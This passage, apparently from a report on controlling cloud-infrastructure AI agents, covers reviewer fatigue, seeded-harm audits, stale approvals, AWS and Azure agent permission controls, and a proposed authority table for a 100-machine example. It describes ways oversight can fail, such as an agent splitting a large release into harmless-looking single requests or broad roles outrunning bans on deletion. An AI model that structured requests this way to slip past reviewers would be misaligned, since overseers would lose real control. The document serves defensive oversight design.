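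Frequent approval requests are likely to make reviewers less careful. If one proposal in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who gets 288 a day should approve about 285 and reject about three. Spending 30 seconds on each would take almost two and a half hours a day, and 30 seconds is rarely enough to find out who else uses a machine. After a few weeks of approving nearly everything, a reviewer may stop checking properly.

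How much reviewers' attention declines will depend on the reviewers and the number of requests, so a company should measure it. It could mix deliberately harmful proposals in with the real ones and block them from running even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The company could then check whether they catch fewer at the end of a shift or after a long series of good proposals.

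Approval can also fail because of how the agent presents its requests. If it asks to release 40 machines one at a time, each request looks harmless, so the reviewer needs to see the running total. A request can also go out of date. If the reviewer takes 40 minutes to answer, the machine may no longer be idle. The slow DNS Enactor at AWS had the same problem. The system should recheck the conditions just before it makes an approved change, and approvals should expire after a short time.

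### What companies do now

Most deployed agents seem to have fairly little freedom. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output of 74% of the agents, but only 31 respondents answered that question. Checking output also isn't the same as approving each action.

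Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, some of which run infrastructure agents. One of these agents could only read data and write bug reports for engineers. Another made recommendations, which engineers then carried out. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore without a fixed workflow, in a sandbox with strict automatic tests. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to keep control.

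The researchers collected this evidence between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and the systems came from 26 fields. It is therefore only a rough guide to cloud operations in late 2026. A limit on steps is also weak protection for a cluster, because deleting a production environment may take a single step.

AWS's DevOps Agent could investigate problems but not change anything until 25 August 2026. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested the new ability to make changes and described the controls:

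1. The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the most it can ever do.
2. AWS keeps its own list of supported operations, and the agent can't use any others.
3. A person approves each change.
4. The agent gets temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources.

Some operations remain off limits even if the role allows them and a person approves. The agent won't delete resources such as servers, databases or storage, and it won't alter the boundaries that restrict permissions. It also won't pass a role to another program, because that could indirectly expand what the agent can do.

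In Takayama's first test, the agent couldn't restore a missing firewall rule because the operation wasn't on AWS's list, even though the role permitted it. In another test, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

The role has become much broader, which makes the other controls more important. The AWS policy for this role permitted ten named operations in June, but the August version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) permits nearly everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials. A ban on deletion also doesn't cover every operation with a similar effect. For example, the June policy allowed resizing a group of servers, and setting the size to zero removes them all. The person approving a resize therefore has to check the new size as well as the name of the operation.

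Microsoft leaves more of the choice to customers of Azure SRE Agent, who set whether the agent asks before it acts (its run mode) and which resources it can reach (its permissions). Microsoft recommends requiring approval for production incidents and security alerts, and letting the agent act on its own for test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. Microsoft says the agent can run any action available through Azure's command-line tool, so these settings matter a great deal.

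Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* restricts approval to administrators. An agent with read-only permissions must ask an administrator for authorisation before making a change, even in autonomous mode. It then uses the administrator's permissions for that operation and, according to Microsoft, doesn't keep them. Kiro also had its operator's permissions, but reportedly didn't have to ask before each change. Limiting the agent's use of those permissions to one operation is safer, though an administrator with broad rights could still authorise something very damaging.

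Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the triggers for which people consistently approve its proposals. This is a sensible way to reduce the number of requests, but the approvals are weak evidence of safety. A trigger that fires five times a week produces only 20 approvals in four weeks. Even if none of those changes caused harm, the true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 14%. Consistent approval also shows only that the reviewers agreed with the agent. A customer should check what happened to other services after each change, and wait for at least one month-end if month-end work uses the same machines.

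### Permissions for the 100-machine example

With 60 web machines, 30 for the nightly invoicing job and ten spares, the company could divide the agent's authority like this:

| Change | Authority |
|---|---|
| Read telemetry and the schedule of jobs | Agent alone |
| Replace a failed machine with a spare, then rent a new spare | Agent alone |
| Rent extra machines, up to 240 machine-hours a day | Agent alone |
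| Take up to three web machines out of service for a day, but keep paying for them | Agent alone |
| Release those machines after the trial | Web team approves |
| Give the invoicing job fewer machines or a later start | Invoicing team approves |
| Rent more than the daily limit | Budget owner approves |
| Release reserved machines or reduce the number of spares to save money | Never |
| Delete disks or backups | Never |
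| Edit alerts, reservations, limits or its own permissions | Never |

A separate program would enforce these rules under an account the agent can't use. If the agent asked to release all 40 idle machines, the program would refuse without asking a person for approval, because the remaining 60 couldn't run the web service and the invoicing job together. If people decided the company needed fewer spare machines, they would change the rule themselves.

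The rule about spares has to let the agent use one when another machine fails, which it couldn't do if ten machines always had to be empty. The rule should restrict giving spares away, and separately require replacing any that the agent uses.

The agent may add capacity quickly because waiting could leave customers without a service. Each day, it can add up to 10% of the capacity the company normally pays for, enough to run 30 extra machines for eight hours. This limit also caps the bill from fake traffic.

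The one-day trial makes the agent's cost-cutting easier to reverse. Suppose the agent takes three web machines out of service. If errors rise or the slowest 1% of requests take too long, the program puts the machines back at once, whether or not the provider has any for rent. If the trial goes well, the agent asks the web team for approval to release them. Waiting a day means losing 72 machine-hours of savings once, after which the release saves that much every day. The team gets at most one such request a day, so it has time to check customers' complaints, planned promotions and anything else the trial might have missed.

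The people who would suffer if a change went wrong should be the ones to approve it. For example, the invoicing team might agree to run its job on 26 machines and finish just before 5:30. The team would then change its own reservation, and the agent could ask to release the other four machines. If the budget owner made that decision alone, the company would have the same problem as with a weighted score, where one team's savings can outweigh another team's delay.

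If nobody answers a request for approval, nothing changes. For a release, the delay wastes a few machine-hours. For an emergency repair, it could leave the service down all night, so these repairs need a different arrangement, such as a second person on call and a short list of restarts that the agent may carry out alone.

The company could later allow trials with five machines instead of three, or let the agent release a machine without asking if similar releases have caused no trouble. It should base these decisions on results that include the nightly job and the month-end peak. It should also return to the original limits when it changes the model behind the agent, because a good record with one model may be weak evidence of how the next will behave. Pan and colleagues report that newer models can break existing workflows, and that some teams keep old models running for this reason.
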